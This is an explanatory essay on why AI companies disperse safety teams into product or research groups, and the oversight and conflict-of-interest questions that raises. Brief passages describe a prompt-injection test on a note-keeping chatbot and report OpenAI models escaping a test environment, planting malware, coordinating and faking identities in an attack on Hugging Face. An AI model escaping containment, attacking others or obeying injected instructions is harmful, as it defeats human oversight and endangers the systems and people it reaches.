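# Why AI companies move safety staff into product teams, and the conflicts of interest that follow

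## What AI safety staff do, and what it means to move them

AI safety staff are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce harm from their company's AI systems. Their titles (ethics, responsible AI, integrity, alignment, preparedness) and their place in the organisation vary. Since about 2020 the large AI companies have reorganised them repeatedly, often by breaking up a separate safety unit and sending its members to the groups that build products, infrastructure or models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the companies argue that safety work does more good when spread throughout the firm than when confined to one team, while critics hold that only a dedicated team gets the resources and influence the work needs. The critics are worried about conflicts of interest, because a reviewer may end up working for a manager whose own success depends on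 shipping the system under review.

### Four kinds of work

Ethics and responsible-AI advisers work with designers and engineers while a product is still being developed. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had roughly 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes Judgment Call, a role-playing game the team designed to help product designers picture possible harms. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read the company's AI principles and not know how they applied. The team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where none existed.

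Integrity and abuse teams, which many companies call trust and safety, deal mostly with systems already in use and the people who misuse them, such as fraudsters, spammers and makers of fake intimate images. They work from user reports and logs.

Other specialists test for the worst harm a model could help someone cause. At Google, a team of about 90 people assesses the risks of the Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on a Russian technology site. OpenAI's counterpart, the Preparedness team, assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

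Finally, alignment researchers try to make the model itself share the goals of the people who use it. They run training experiments, so they need computing power as much as colleagues. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to the work (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026).

These jobs can overlap. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026, oversaw both alignment and dangerous-capability testing. At other companies, separate teams do this work, and a company can close one safety team while others continue. Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risk at Microsoft after it closed its Ethics and Society team.

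### One feature, from design to release

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep notes on what each user says and use them in later conversations. A product manager writes a short plan, and an adviser who reads it at this stage can ask what the notes should leave out, such as a diagnosis, a password, or a teenager's account of trouble at home. Changing the plan only requires editing a paragraph, but the adviser is guessing because nobody has built anything to measure yet.

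Engineers then build a prototype and testers attack it. For example, the testers might hide an instruction in a web page, have the chatbot read the page, and check whether the instruction gets into the notes and steers a conversation a week later (a form of prompt injection). They measure how often the attack succeeds, say 4 times in 100 attempts. The engineers can add filters or limit the feature to adults, and the testers run the attack again. Alignment researchers and capability testers will have done most of their work even earlier, on the underlying model, so a feature team that picks up a finished model inherits whatever they found or missed.

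The next step is launch review, where someone compares the test results with the company's requirements and the decision is to ship, ship with conditions, or wait. By then, a launch date has usually been set. After release, staff monitor for abuse, investigate complaints and, if things go badly, ask for the feature to be switched off.

Microsoft divides the work in much the same way. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists the stages as govern (set the rules), map (identify risks), measure, manage (reduce the risks) and release, with more mapping, measuring and managing afterwards. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and conducted more than 450 reviews of what it classes as sensitive uses. The larger figure is about ten per working day. At that rate, most reviews can hardly be long deliberations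 by a small committee, and much of the reviewing must rely on tests that someone ran earlier.

### What a reviewer can do with a finding

The tester who found that 4 attacks in 100 succeed, and who thinks that is too many, could have any of four levels of power over the release. The weakest is consultation. She writes the finding in the review document and the product manager reads it, but the manager may ship anyway. If she can escalate, she may take the disagreement to someone above or outside the product team, which helps only if that person has the authority to act and wants to. If she has sign-off, the release cannot go ahead until she or her unit approves, although the rules may let a more senior executive approve in her place. A veto is stronger still, because her refusal stands even against the executive who wants the launch, and she can use it at a stage where nobody has asked for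 her approval.

The number of reviews a team does is a poor guide to which of these powers it has. Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed more than 500 internal projects in one year, including the Bard chatbot, but most teams at the company didn't have to seek its guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

People who do this work would like more authority. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners, who commonly described a lack of accountability and misaligned incentives. The researchers then took their early findings to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where the first recommendation was to create veto power at several levels of the organisation. This is good evidence of what practitioners think is missing, but it doesn't measure how a veto affects products.

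### Where the staff can sit

In one arrangement, the company keeps a central unit outside the groups whose work it examines. The unit has its own head, budget and reporting line (the chain of managers who set tasks, rate work and decide pay). Google moved in this direction in February 2021, when it gathered its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Units often fit this description only in part. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was separate from the product groups, but it belonged to the company's AI organisation, and John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told its members that it would shrink.

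Embedding is the opposite arrangement, in which each member of the safety staff joins a product, infrastructure or model-development group and works for that group's manager. Meta embedded its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Some members went to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*.

A company can also combine the two, with a central hub that writes the rules and embedded staff who apply them. At Microsoft, for example, the Office of Responsible AI supplies policy and governance expertise, which the company presents as the foundation for building responsibility into products, and people in the product teams put the rules into practice.

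Finally, a company can place its safety group inside research, with the people who train the models. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety.

### What changes when people move

When safety staff move into a product team, the organisation chart shows who their new manager is. The move may or may not change other things, including their budget, tasks, access to information and power to stop a release.

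In late August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the 90-person responsibility team would leave Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, for global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move changes the team's manager but not, on paper, its task, and the dispute was about what else would change. Staff worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models, while Darth Sahara reported assurances from Google's Helen King on access and resources. Two years earlier Google had moved people the other way to improve their access. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told employees that Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*).

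A safety team can lack resources even if nobody moves it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained when he left in May 2024 that the company had not put enough computing power into the problem, and his team still existed during the period he described. The work of someone who stays can also narrow. Dylan Scandinaro ran Preparedness until July 2026, then took on one part of the field, the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

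The power to stop a release is the hardest of the five to see from outside. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Chen's statement explaining the July 2026 merger, in which he spoke of safety work having "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. That could mean that safety staff must sign off on a launch, but it could equally mean that they only attend the meeting.

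Because a company can close a unit while its people and tasks continue, two people can describe one event in opposite words and both be accurate. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the separate subjects. The unit was disbanded in the sense that it no longer had one leader for all its work, but its people and tasks carried on, which fits the companies' usual word, "integrated". An outsider can't tell from either word who could now halt a launch.

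Softer wording does not guarantee that a team will last. In October 2022 Montgomery assured the Ethics and Society team that it was "evolving" and would not go away, but he eliminated it about five months later.

A transfer also differs from a loss of staff. Meta recruited the founders and employees of Virtue AI, a security start-up, in June 2026 and let them go about four months later without embedding them in any team, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Staff numbers can also fall without an announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), only about 16 remained by August 2024, which he attributed to individuals giving up one at a time. This is one former insider's count, but it covers a loss that a chart of teams would not show.

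### The moves since 2020

The first of the main cases was at Facebook, which split up its civic integrity team in December 2020. In September 2022 the company, by then called Meta, dissolved a second unit, Responsible Innovation.

| Date | Company | Unit | Reported size | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Google | Responsible-AI teams | – | One central organisation under Marian Croak | Grant and Bass |
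| October 2022 | Microsoft | Ethics and Society | About 30 at its 2020 peak; about 7 after the cut | Other parts of Microsoft, with product teams as the stated aim | Platformer |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Remainder of Ethics and Society | About 7 | Layoffs | Platformer |
| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI | – | Generative AI product team; AI infrastructure | ITPro |
| Early 2024 | Google | Responsible Innovation | – | Trust and safety, within global affairs (90% of the team) | Digital Watch |
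| April 2024 | Google | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | – | Google DeepMind | Pichai |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment | – | Research teams | Axios |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | AGI Readiness | – | – | The Next Web |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment | – | Leader became "chief futurist" | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Safety teams | – | Joint research and safety organisation under Mia Glaese | The Next Web |
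| End of July 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness | – | Existing teams, by subject (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | The Next Web |
| September 2026 (planned) | Google | AI responsibility team | About 90 | Global affairs | DIGITIMES |
| October 2026 | Meta | Virtue AI recruits | – | Left the company | People Matters |

The dates in a list like this cannot show that one event caused another. OpenAI split up its Preparedness team weeks after its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the split cannot have caused the attack. In August, after the split, the company slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. The Next Web rightly notes that the sequence does not prove a connection, so the slowdown is not proof that the new arrangement works.

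Only two of these moves, Microsoft's in October 2022 and Meta's in November 2023, sent people towards product teams. Google sent staff to its model-building laboratory once and to global affairs twice. OpenAI, which has more entries than any other company, put Superalignment's work into research teams in 2024 and its remaining safety teams under a research executive in 2026. Safety reviewers therefore ended up working for product managers in only a minority of cases. According to The Next Web, critics raise a similar objection to moves into research. They argue that a safety team that reports inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately.

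## The case for putting safety staff in product teams

Companies that break up a central safety unit usually argue that it was too far from the work. Meta made this argument most fully in June 2022, when it reorganised all of its AI teams, including the one responsible for safety. In *Building with AI across all of Meta* (Meta, 2022), Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, granted that a central AI organisation had given the company leverage in some areas. But he wrote that the central teams had found it hard to integrate their work into products as deeply as they hoped, and that central approaches reach their limits when "the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams". Meta would therefore return ownership of its AI systems to the product groups, on condition that they kept advancing the technology as well as supporting existing systems.

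Most of the systems Bosworth had in mind were for things like recommendations and advertising, but the same problem can arise with a safety test. Suppose a central team designs a good test for instructions hidden in web pages and passes it to the engineers who are building a chatbot. If the engineers have no time to run it, or can't tell what to change when the chatbot fails, the test doesn't protect users. Supporters of embedding conclude that the people who build a feature should also answer for the harm it causes. A separate unit that answers for the harm but can't change the code has to ask engineers for every fix, and they have little reason to agree if they don't answer for the harm themselves. This arrangement only works if the company holds the product manager to account for complaints about harm, as well as giving credit for launching on time.

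Meta did not at first apply this reasoning to its own safety staff. According to Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022), Meta moved much of its AI work into product teams but put its Responsible AI team in a group called Social Impact. Most of the team moved to generative AI 17 months later.

### Advice before the design is fixed

Mark Chen reorganised OpenAI in July 2026 mainly so that safety staff could influence decisions earlier. Supporters of embedding have the same aim, although Chen put the safety teams under a research executive rather than a product manager. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) summarises his reasoning as including safety in model decisions from the start, where it had been a final check before launch.

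Early advice is valuable because later decisions depend on earlier ones. By the time the chatbot that keeps notes on its users is ready for launch, engineers have written the code that picks out what to note, a database holds the notes from months of trials, and other features may read from it. Leaving out medical details at that stage means rewriting the code, cleaning the database, rerunning the tests and probably delaying the launch.

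Late fixes can be even harder with a model. Zeff reported for WIRED that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week of the reorganisation, and that OpenAI itself said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with its predecessors. A launch reviewer can measure such behaviour, but changing it may take more training, which is the researchers' job.

Software engineers call moving checks earlier "shift left", because project schedules run from left to right. In security, this means that developers think through likely attacks while they design a program and scan the code as they write it, instead of waiting for a specialist to attack the finished product. The usual economic argument comes from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which estimated that in large projects, fixing an error after delivery could cost up to about a hundred times as much as fixing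 it at the start. But Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined 171 software projects in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017) and found that late fixes did not consistently take much more effort than early ones. So early review probably doesn't save money on every defect, but the argument is more convincing for choices that are hard to reverse, such as what data to train a model on or what to store about users.

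Safety staff can also give early advice without changing managers. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's new approach to software security, in which a central security team assigned an adviser to each product team at the start of a project and conducted an independent final review before release.

Some of the dissolved AI units were also meant to work early. Margaret Stewart, the Meta vice president who set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, wrote that it existed to help product teams "proactively surface and address potential harms", according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Microsoft's Ethics and Society team sat outside the product groups but worked with designers. If these teams arrived too late, their companies could have required product managers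 to call them sooner. Supporters of embedding therefore need to show an advantage that a central adviser can't have to justify changing who manages safety staff.

### What an insider can see

The best argument for putting safety staff in product teams may be that they learn more about the product. Meta said in November 2023 that it wanted to bring its Responsible AI staff closer to the development of core products and technologies, according to The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). The previous month, Meta had started rolling out tools that generate image backgrounds and variations of text for advertisers. Someone who reviews such a tool from outside the team learns about it mainly from what the team submits, perhaps a description, some test results and a proposed launch date. A colleague inside the team also sees abandoned versions and hears which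 advertisers are asking for fewer restrictions.

Safety testers in a model-development group can learn more if they have access to checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save at intervals during training. They may notice that a dangerous skill or a habit of deceiving users appeared between one checkpoint and the next, and can then ask what changed in the data or the training method. Testers who first receive the finished model know only that the problem exists.

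A company could use rules to give a central reviewer much of the information that embedded staff have, for example by granting her an account on the training system, copying her into planning documents and requiring the team to report failed tests. But rules can't easily give her informal knowledge. An engineer may mention over lunch that a filter was rushed and nobody expects it to hold, but he is unlikely to write that on a form for a review board. A reviewer embedded in the team is more likely to hear it. She may also be less willing to repeat it outside the team, because she depends on the same colleagues and manager.

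ITPro mostly criticized Meta's move but conceded that embedding made sense "to a degree", because people responsible for ethical AI could bring alternative voices into development. Including those voices in the discussion doesn't guarantee that they change what the company ships. Interviews with practitioners give some evidence on whether they do.

### Specialists for each product

When Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, it argued that one small team could not cover everything. The team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others, while the company ran Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and a virtual-reality business. Eric Porterfield, a Meta spokesman, said the resources were better spent on "more issue-specific teams", in the Wall Street Journal's words (reproduced in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*). He also told CNET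 that Meta was "deploying dedicated teams of experts into priority product areas" (quoted in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*).

Specialists have an advantage. Someone who has spent three years on harassment in virtual reality knows that other people's avatars can surround a user, and that a tool for blocking text messages won't help her. A generalist who reviews a headset one day and a payment service the next may not think of this.

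Porterfield's two phrases describe different arrangements, though. An issue-specific team follows one kind of harm, such as fraud, through every product, while experts placed in a product area deal with whatever harms that product causes. A company can have issue-specific teams without embedding anyone, since a central unit can be divided by issue, much as OpenAI's head of safety has a separate leader for each area of risk. Expertise is therefore a reason to divide a general team's work among specialists, but it doesn't settle who should manage them.

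Dividing the work also makes it easier to miss harms that don't fit the categories. In Sinclair's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, Zvika Krieger, who had led Responsible Innovation, said the team was involved in the decision not to let users of Facebook's dating app filter results by race. A fraud or child-safety team would have had little reason to raise this issue, but a reviewer embedded in the dating group might have raised it, if the company had hired one and she thought it was part of her job.

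Meta's Porterfield answered the worry about lost capacity by saying that more people were working on responsible innovation within product teams than two years earlier. After closing its Ethics and Society team, Microsoft similarly told Platformer that it had increased the number of people across its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. Neither company's quoted statement included a figure. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, because it could include both full-time specialists and engineers who spend an hour a week on a safety checklist. Taylor noted that Meta was also cutting costs in 2022, and critics suspect that companies have unstated motives.

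### When releases outrun reviewers

Microsoft and OpenAI both gave speed as a reason for moving safety staff into product teams. In October 2022 John Montgomery told Microsoft's Ethics and Society team that the company's two most senior technology leaders wanted to get the newest OpenAI models to customers very quickly, and that much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure. According to Platformer, he described the change as "putting more of the energy within the individual product teams". Chen wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Zeff reported the memo, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quoted it.

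A central unit can run short of reviewers when product teams release more often. As an invented example, suppose that 24 reviewers (about the size of Meta's Responsible Innovation team) serve 100 product teams, and that each release needs 2.5 person-weeks of review. If every team releases once in 12 weeks, the reviews take 100 × 2.5 = 250 person-weeks and the reviewers have 24 × 12 = 288, which leaves a little room for holidays and unexpected work. If the teams release every 6 weeks instead, each round of reviews still takes 250 person-weeks, but the reviewers have only 24 × 6 = 144.

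If the reviewers spread their time evenly, each release gets 1.44 person-weeks, or about seven working days instead of twelve and a half. If they insist on full reviews, they finish 57 releases per cycle, and the other 43 either wait or go out unreviewed. If all 43 wait, the backlog passes 80 after two cycles, which is more than the unit could clear in a third even if no new work arrived. The company could also hire 18 more reviewers, automate some of the tests, or reserve full reviews for the riskiest products. Microsoft already sorts its cases to some extent, with a separate review for uses it classes as sensitive.

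If the 24 reviewers were embedded, each would cover about four product teams, and together they would still have 144 person-weeks every six weeks. Embedding them helps only if it makes each review shorter. It might, because a reviewer who already knows the product doesn't have to learn what it does. The table shows how much difference this would make.

| Release cycle | Assumption | Person-weeks per review | Needed per cycle | Available per cycle |
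|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | Central unit | 2.5 | 250 | 288 |
| 6 weeks | Central unit, same work per release | 2.5 | 250 | 144 |
| 6 weeks | Embedded staff save a week of background reading | 1.5 | 150 | 144 |
| 6 weeks | Central unit, each release half as large and half the work | 1.25 | 125 | 144 |

In the third row, embedding almost closes the gap, which counts in its favour. But the last row shows that shorter cycles need not overload a central unit. A team that releases twice as often may change half as much each time, and if the review work shrinks in proportion, the original 24 people can cope. The central unit's workload therefore depends on how much of a review has to be repeated however small the change. That may be very little for a new button in an app but nearly everything for a newly trained model, because training can alter the model's behaviour in places the developers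 weren't trying to change. This makes Chen's argument stronger for models than Montgomery's is for ordinary product features.

The arithmetic also leaves out an advantage of a central unit, which can put six people on one worrying launch and none on a routine update. A company can't easily reassign embedded reviewers who report to different managers, so one may be overwhelmed while another has little to do.

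### Safety as everyone's job

Elon Musk went further than any of these executives in February 2026. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi posted former employees' complaints about safety at xAI, Musk's AI company. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", and that it was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest car and rocket.

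When a company has a safety department, its engineers can come to believe that safety is someone else's problem and that the department will catch their mistakes. If the department has no power, they are wrong, and so are outsiders who are reassured by its existence. A company where every engineer feels responsible for safety might do better than one with a group of specialists nobody listens to.

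A company could follow Musk's principle without employing any safety specialists, whereas embedding keeps them, so his position isn't really an argument for embedding. As thezvi replied, safety should be everyone's job, but so should security, quality and recruiting, and those still need dedicated teams. Some safety work also needs training that most engineers lack. However much they care about safety, they can't judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon. Easier tasks can also be missed. If any of a hundred engineers could run the test for hidden instructions but none is assigned to do it, it may never be run.

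The examples of Tesla and SpaceX don't help Musk much. According to thezvi, SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team. Those teams do what Musk says nobody there is specially employed to do. thezvi also pointed to Tesla's Environmental, Health and Safety team, but that is a weaker rebuttal because teams with that name mostly protect workers and the environment rather than drivers. thezvi's evidence on whether Tesla's car is the safest is also thin, since it consists of four chatbots' opinions. And if the problem with a safety department is that it lacks power, the company can give it power.

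### What happened to privacy staff

The most encouraging evidence for embedding safety staff comes from a study of privacy staff, whom companies have employed for longer. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and Britain. They found the deepest privacy practices at leading firms in the United States and Germany. These firms put people with privacy expertise in the business units and assigned specialists to the processes that used the most personal data, so that employees could raise problems during design instead of waiting for a legal department to check the finished product.

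The same firms also had a powerful central privacy officer with access to senior management and the board. This officer dealt with regulators and privacy advocates, and could use their concerns to win arguments inside the firm. Embedded staff could therefore take the officer a problem that their own unit wouldn't solve. By contrast, Montgomery said in 2022 that Microsoft's central hub was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities" to the product teams, though the company kept its Office of Responsible AI. Bamberger and Mulligan's findings support having a strong centre with specialists spread around it much more than they support breaking up the centre. But they interviewed privacy leaders about their own firms, and such leaders may overrate their own influence. The interviews also could not measure how much harm the firms' customers avoided.

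Ari Waldman reached a much darker view in *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews with technology employees and internal company documents. Many of the people he studied cared sincerely about privacy, but in their daily work it had come to mean giving users notice, asking for their consent and keeping their data secure. A company can do all of this while collecting as much data as before. Staff came to see completing assessments and checklists as protecting people, while the products kept serving the company's interest in data. Nobody had to overrule the staff, because they had learned to ask only for what product teams could accept.

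If Waldman is right, sitting closer to the product can make a reviewer more useful to her colleagues but less useful to the public. A separate unit can also fill its days with the same forms, but an embedded reviewer hears the product's aims every day from the people who assign her work. In the case of the note-keeping chatbot, she could spend months improving the message that tells users about the notes, with her colleagues' full support, and never ask whether the chatbot should keep notes on teenagers at all.

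## The case for keeping a separate safety unit

People who defend separate safety units want someone at the company whose job is to ask questions that would annoy a manager, and who doesn't work for that manager. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked the company's internal research, said she repeatedly saw conflicts between the public's interests and Facebook's, and that Facebook chose its own (CBS News, *Highlights from 60 Minutes' interview with the Facebook whistleblower*). Jan Leike said on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

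According to The Sociable, Haugen, who worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told the US Senate that the company had betrayed its staff by "dissolving our community and integrating it into just other parts of the company". Her complaint was about the breakup of the team, not job losses. On this view, a company can keep every member of a safety unit and still lose abilities that only the group had.

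### Risks that cross products

Suppose a company has ten AI products and embeds one safety reviewer in each product team. The products form 45 pairs, and nobody is responsible for reviewing how any pair works together. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users may pass review because a false note only makes a later answer odd. A shopping assistant may pass because it buys only what its user wants. If the company then lets the assistant read the chatbot's notes, an instruction hidden in a web page can get into the notes and change what the assistant buys. Someone who reviews both products has a better chance of noticing this risk.

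When OpenAI divided its Preparedness team's work by subject, The Next Web wrote that no single team now had a full view of the risks. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than one subject. The models planted malware, which is a problem for cybersecurity specialists, but they also coordinated with each other and faked identities, which is closer to what alignment researchers study. OpenAI says its subject leaders all report to Saachi Jain, which partly answers the criticism because she can compare their findings. She would still need staff to test how the risks combine.

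Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI when it closed the Ethics and Society team, yet one employee told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products. The employee was not a neutral judge, but an office that writes rules for every product doesn't necessarily examine the products together.

### Colleagues who back an objection

When John Montgomery told Ethics and Society in October 2022 that most of its members would move, an employee asked him to reconsider and spoke of what "this team has always been deeply concerned about". An embedded reviewer has no team to speak for, and may be the only person in the room who doesn't want to launch. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study by Ali, Christin and colleagues, found that technology workers responsible for AI ethics took on great personal risk when they raised problems. It also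 found that frequent reorganisations cut them off from the people and knowledge they relied on. The finding about reorganisations is a reason not to disperse a central unit, and equally a reason not to rebuild one every few years.

A group also has more bargaining power. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure on these companies works partly because they fear they will lose staff and struggle to hire more. If so, a company can more easily ignore a threat to resign from one reviewer than from twenty. Group pressure can still fail, as it did when Montgomery refused his team's request. Staff can also organise without a separate unit. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

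Those three researchers worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until the company fired them around the start of October 2026. Their open letter describes the freedom to raise concerns and consult outside experts without fear as "itself an essential safety mechanism", and claims that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't check either account. If the firings did make former colleagues afraid to speak, having many safety colleagues did not prevent that fear.

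### Work with no launch date

Some safety questions take longer to answer than a product takes to build. Researchers need at least a year to learn whether people who confide in the note-keeping chatbot for that long come to depend on it. A manager who must launch in March has little reason to pay for a study that ends a year later. Members of Ethics and Society told Platformer that Microsoft's leaders lost interest in this kind of long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools faster than rivals.

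David Robinson made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. In three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson also thought the pace made it nearly impossible to change the company's thinking from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

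His experience complicates the case for separate units, because he belonged to one of OpenAI's dedicated safety teams, Safety Systems, and still had reports due at every launch, regardless of who managed him. A separate unit protects slow research only if the company assigns it that kind of research and then lets it work without interruption.

### A team that others can hold to account

A board can summon the head of a separate safety unit, compare the unit's budget with last year's and ask what became of its warnings. If the safety staff are spread across product teams, the board must first find out who they are. The Next Web argued that under OpenAI's old structure, a named team decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could later identify who had made the decision. Naming one responsible executive restores some of this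 accountability. But OpenAI did not publicly name Jain as the executive its risk leaders reported to until it disputed reports that it had disbanded Preparedness.

A separate safety unit would also help outside inspectors know whom to ask. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research and safety organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. One of the four, Apollo Research, disclosed that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. With such narrow access,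 an assessor would learn more from a single team that kept the test results and a record of past disputes, provided its members were on the list.

Research on workplace diversity offers better evidence that making particular people responsible helps. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, examined 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity programmes put more women and Black people into management. Employers that made specific staff or a committee responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains, and their training and mentoring schemes also worked better. The study was a statistical comparison rather than an experiment, and the number of managers is easier to measure than the harms a company avoided. It supports putting someone at the centre of the company in charge of safety, but not doing all the safety work there.

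### Motives the companies don't state

Critics often doubt that companies disperse safety staff to give the staff earlier influence. They suspect that companies want to save money, reduce internal resistance, leave fewer written warnings for a court to find, or look leaner before going public. The evidence for each motive would be different.

| Suspected motive | Expected if it drove the move | Expected if the stated reason did |
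|---|---|---|
| Saving money | Safety jobs and budgets shrink across the company | Jobs move to product teams, and the company refills them when people leave |
| Removing friction | Reviewers lose the power to delay a launch, often soon after a dispute | Reviewers keep their powers and use them earlier |
| Fewer written warnings | Lawyers help plan the move, and staff write fewer findings down | Staff still write findings down, and product teams get them sooner |
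| A leaner look for investors | Other teams that earn nothing close at the same time | The company makes similar moves with no share sale in view |

Cost cutting explains some moves better than others. At Microsoft, the transfers out of Ethics and Society don't look like cost cutting, but the later layoffs do, since they were part of 10,000 job cuts. The Next Web found that nobody on OpenAI's Preparedness team appeared to have lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* called the changes staff cuts.

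To argue that Microsoft moved staff to reduce friction, critics can cite Montgomery's recorded remark that he was moving people because his superiors wanted speed. The remark shows that Microsoft wanted speed, but not necessarily that it wanted fewer objections. Designers and engineers can also speed up a launch by helping to build the product, and members of the team said they generally tried to support product development. Microsoft has not published a list of disputed findings from before and after the move, with the outcome of each, which would help settle the question.

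The worry about written warnings comes from discovery, the American legal process in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. A memo that warns of a harm can later help prove that the company knew about it. A company might therefore prefer an embedded reviewer who raises the problem in a meeting over a unit that writes reports.

The best-documented case concerns Meta's research on teenagers. In October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge examined four documents from November 2022 to July 2023 in which Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* found that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work because of the legal risk. She ruled that Meta couldn't keep the documents confidential because there was probable cause to believe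 it had sought the advice to obscure its liability, but she expressly did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

In January 2026, however, a federal judge in California decided that the same exception to lawyers' confidentiality did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn the first ruling, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had argued on Meta's side.

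Company lawyers probably often advise staff to be careful about what they write. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for such lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. But the judge in Washington didn't describe any mention of a reorganisation in the four documents, and Meta's lawyers could give their advice without one. Court filings also allege that Meta shut down a study after it found evidence that Facebook harmed users' mental health, according to a Reuters report reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group. Meta said the study's method was flawed. If the allegation is true, a company can stop unwelcome research one study at a time, without breaking up a team. Moving safety staff into product teams might even make their documents harder to control, because lawyers would have to watch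 many teams instead of one unit.

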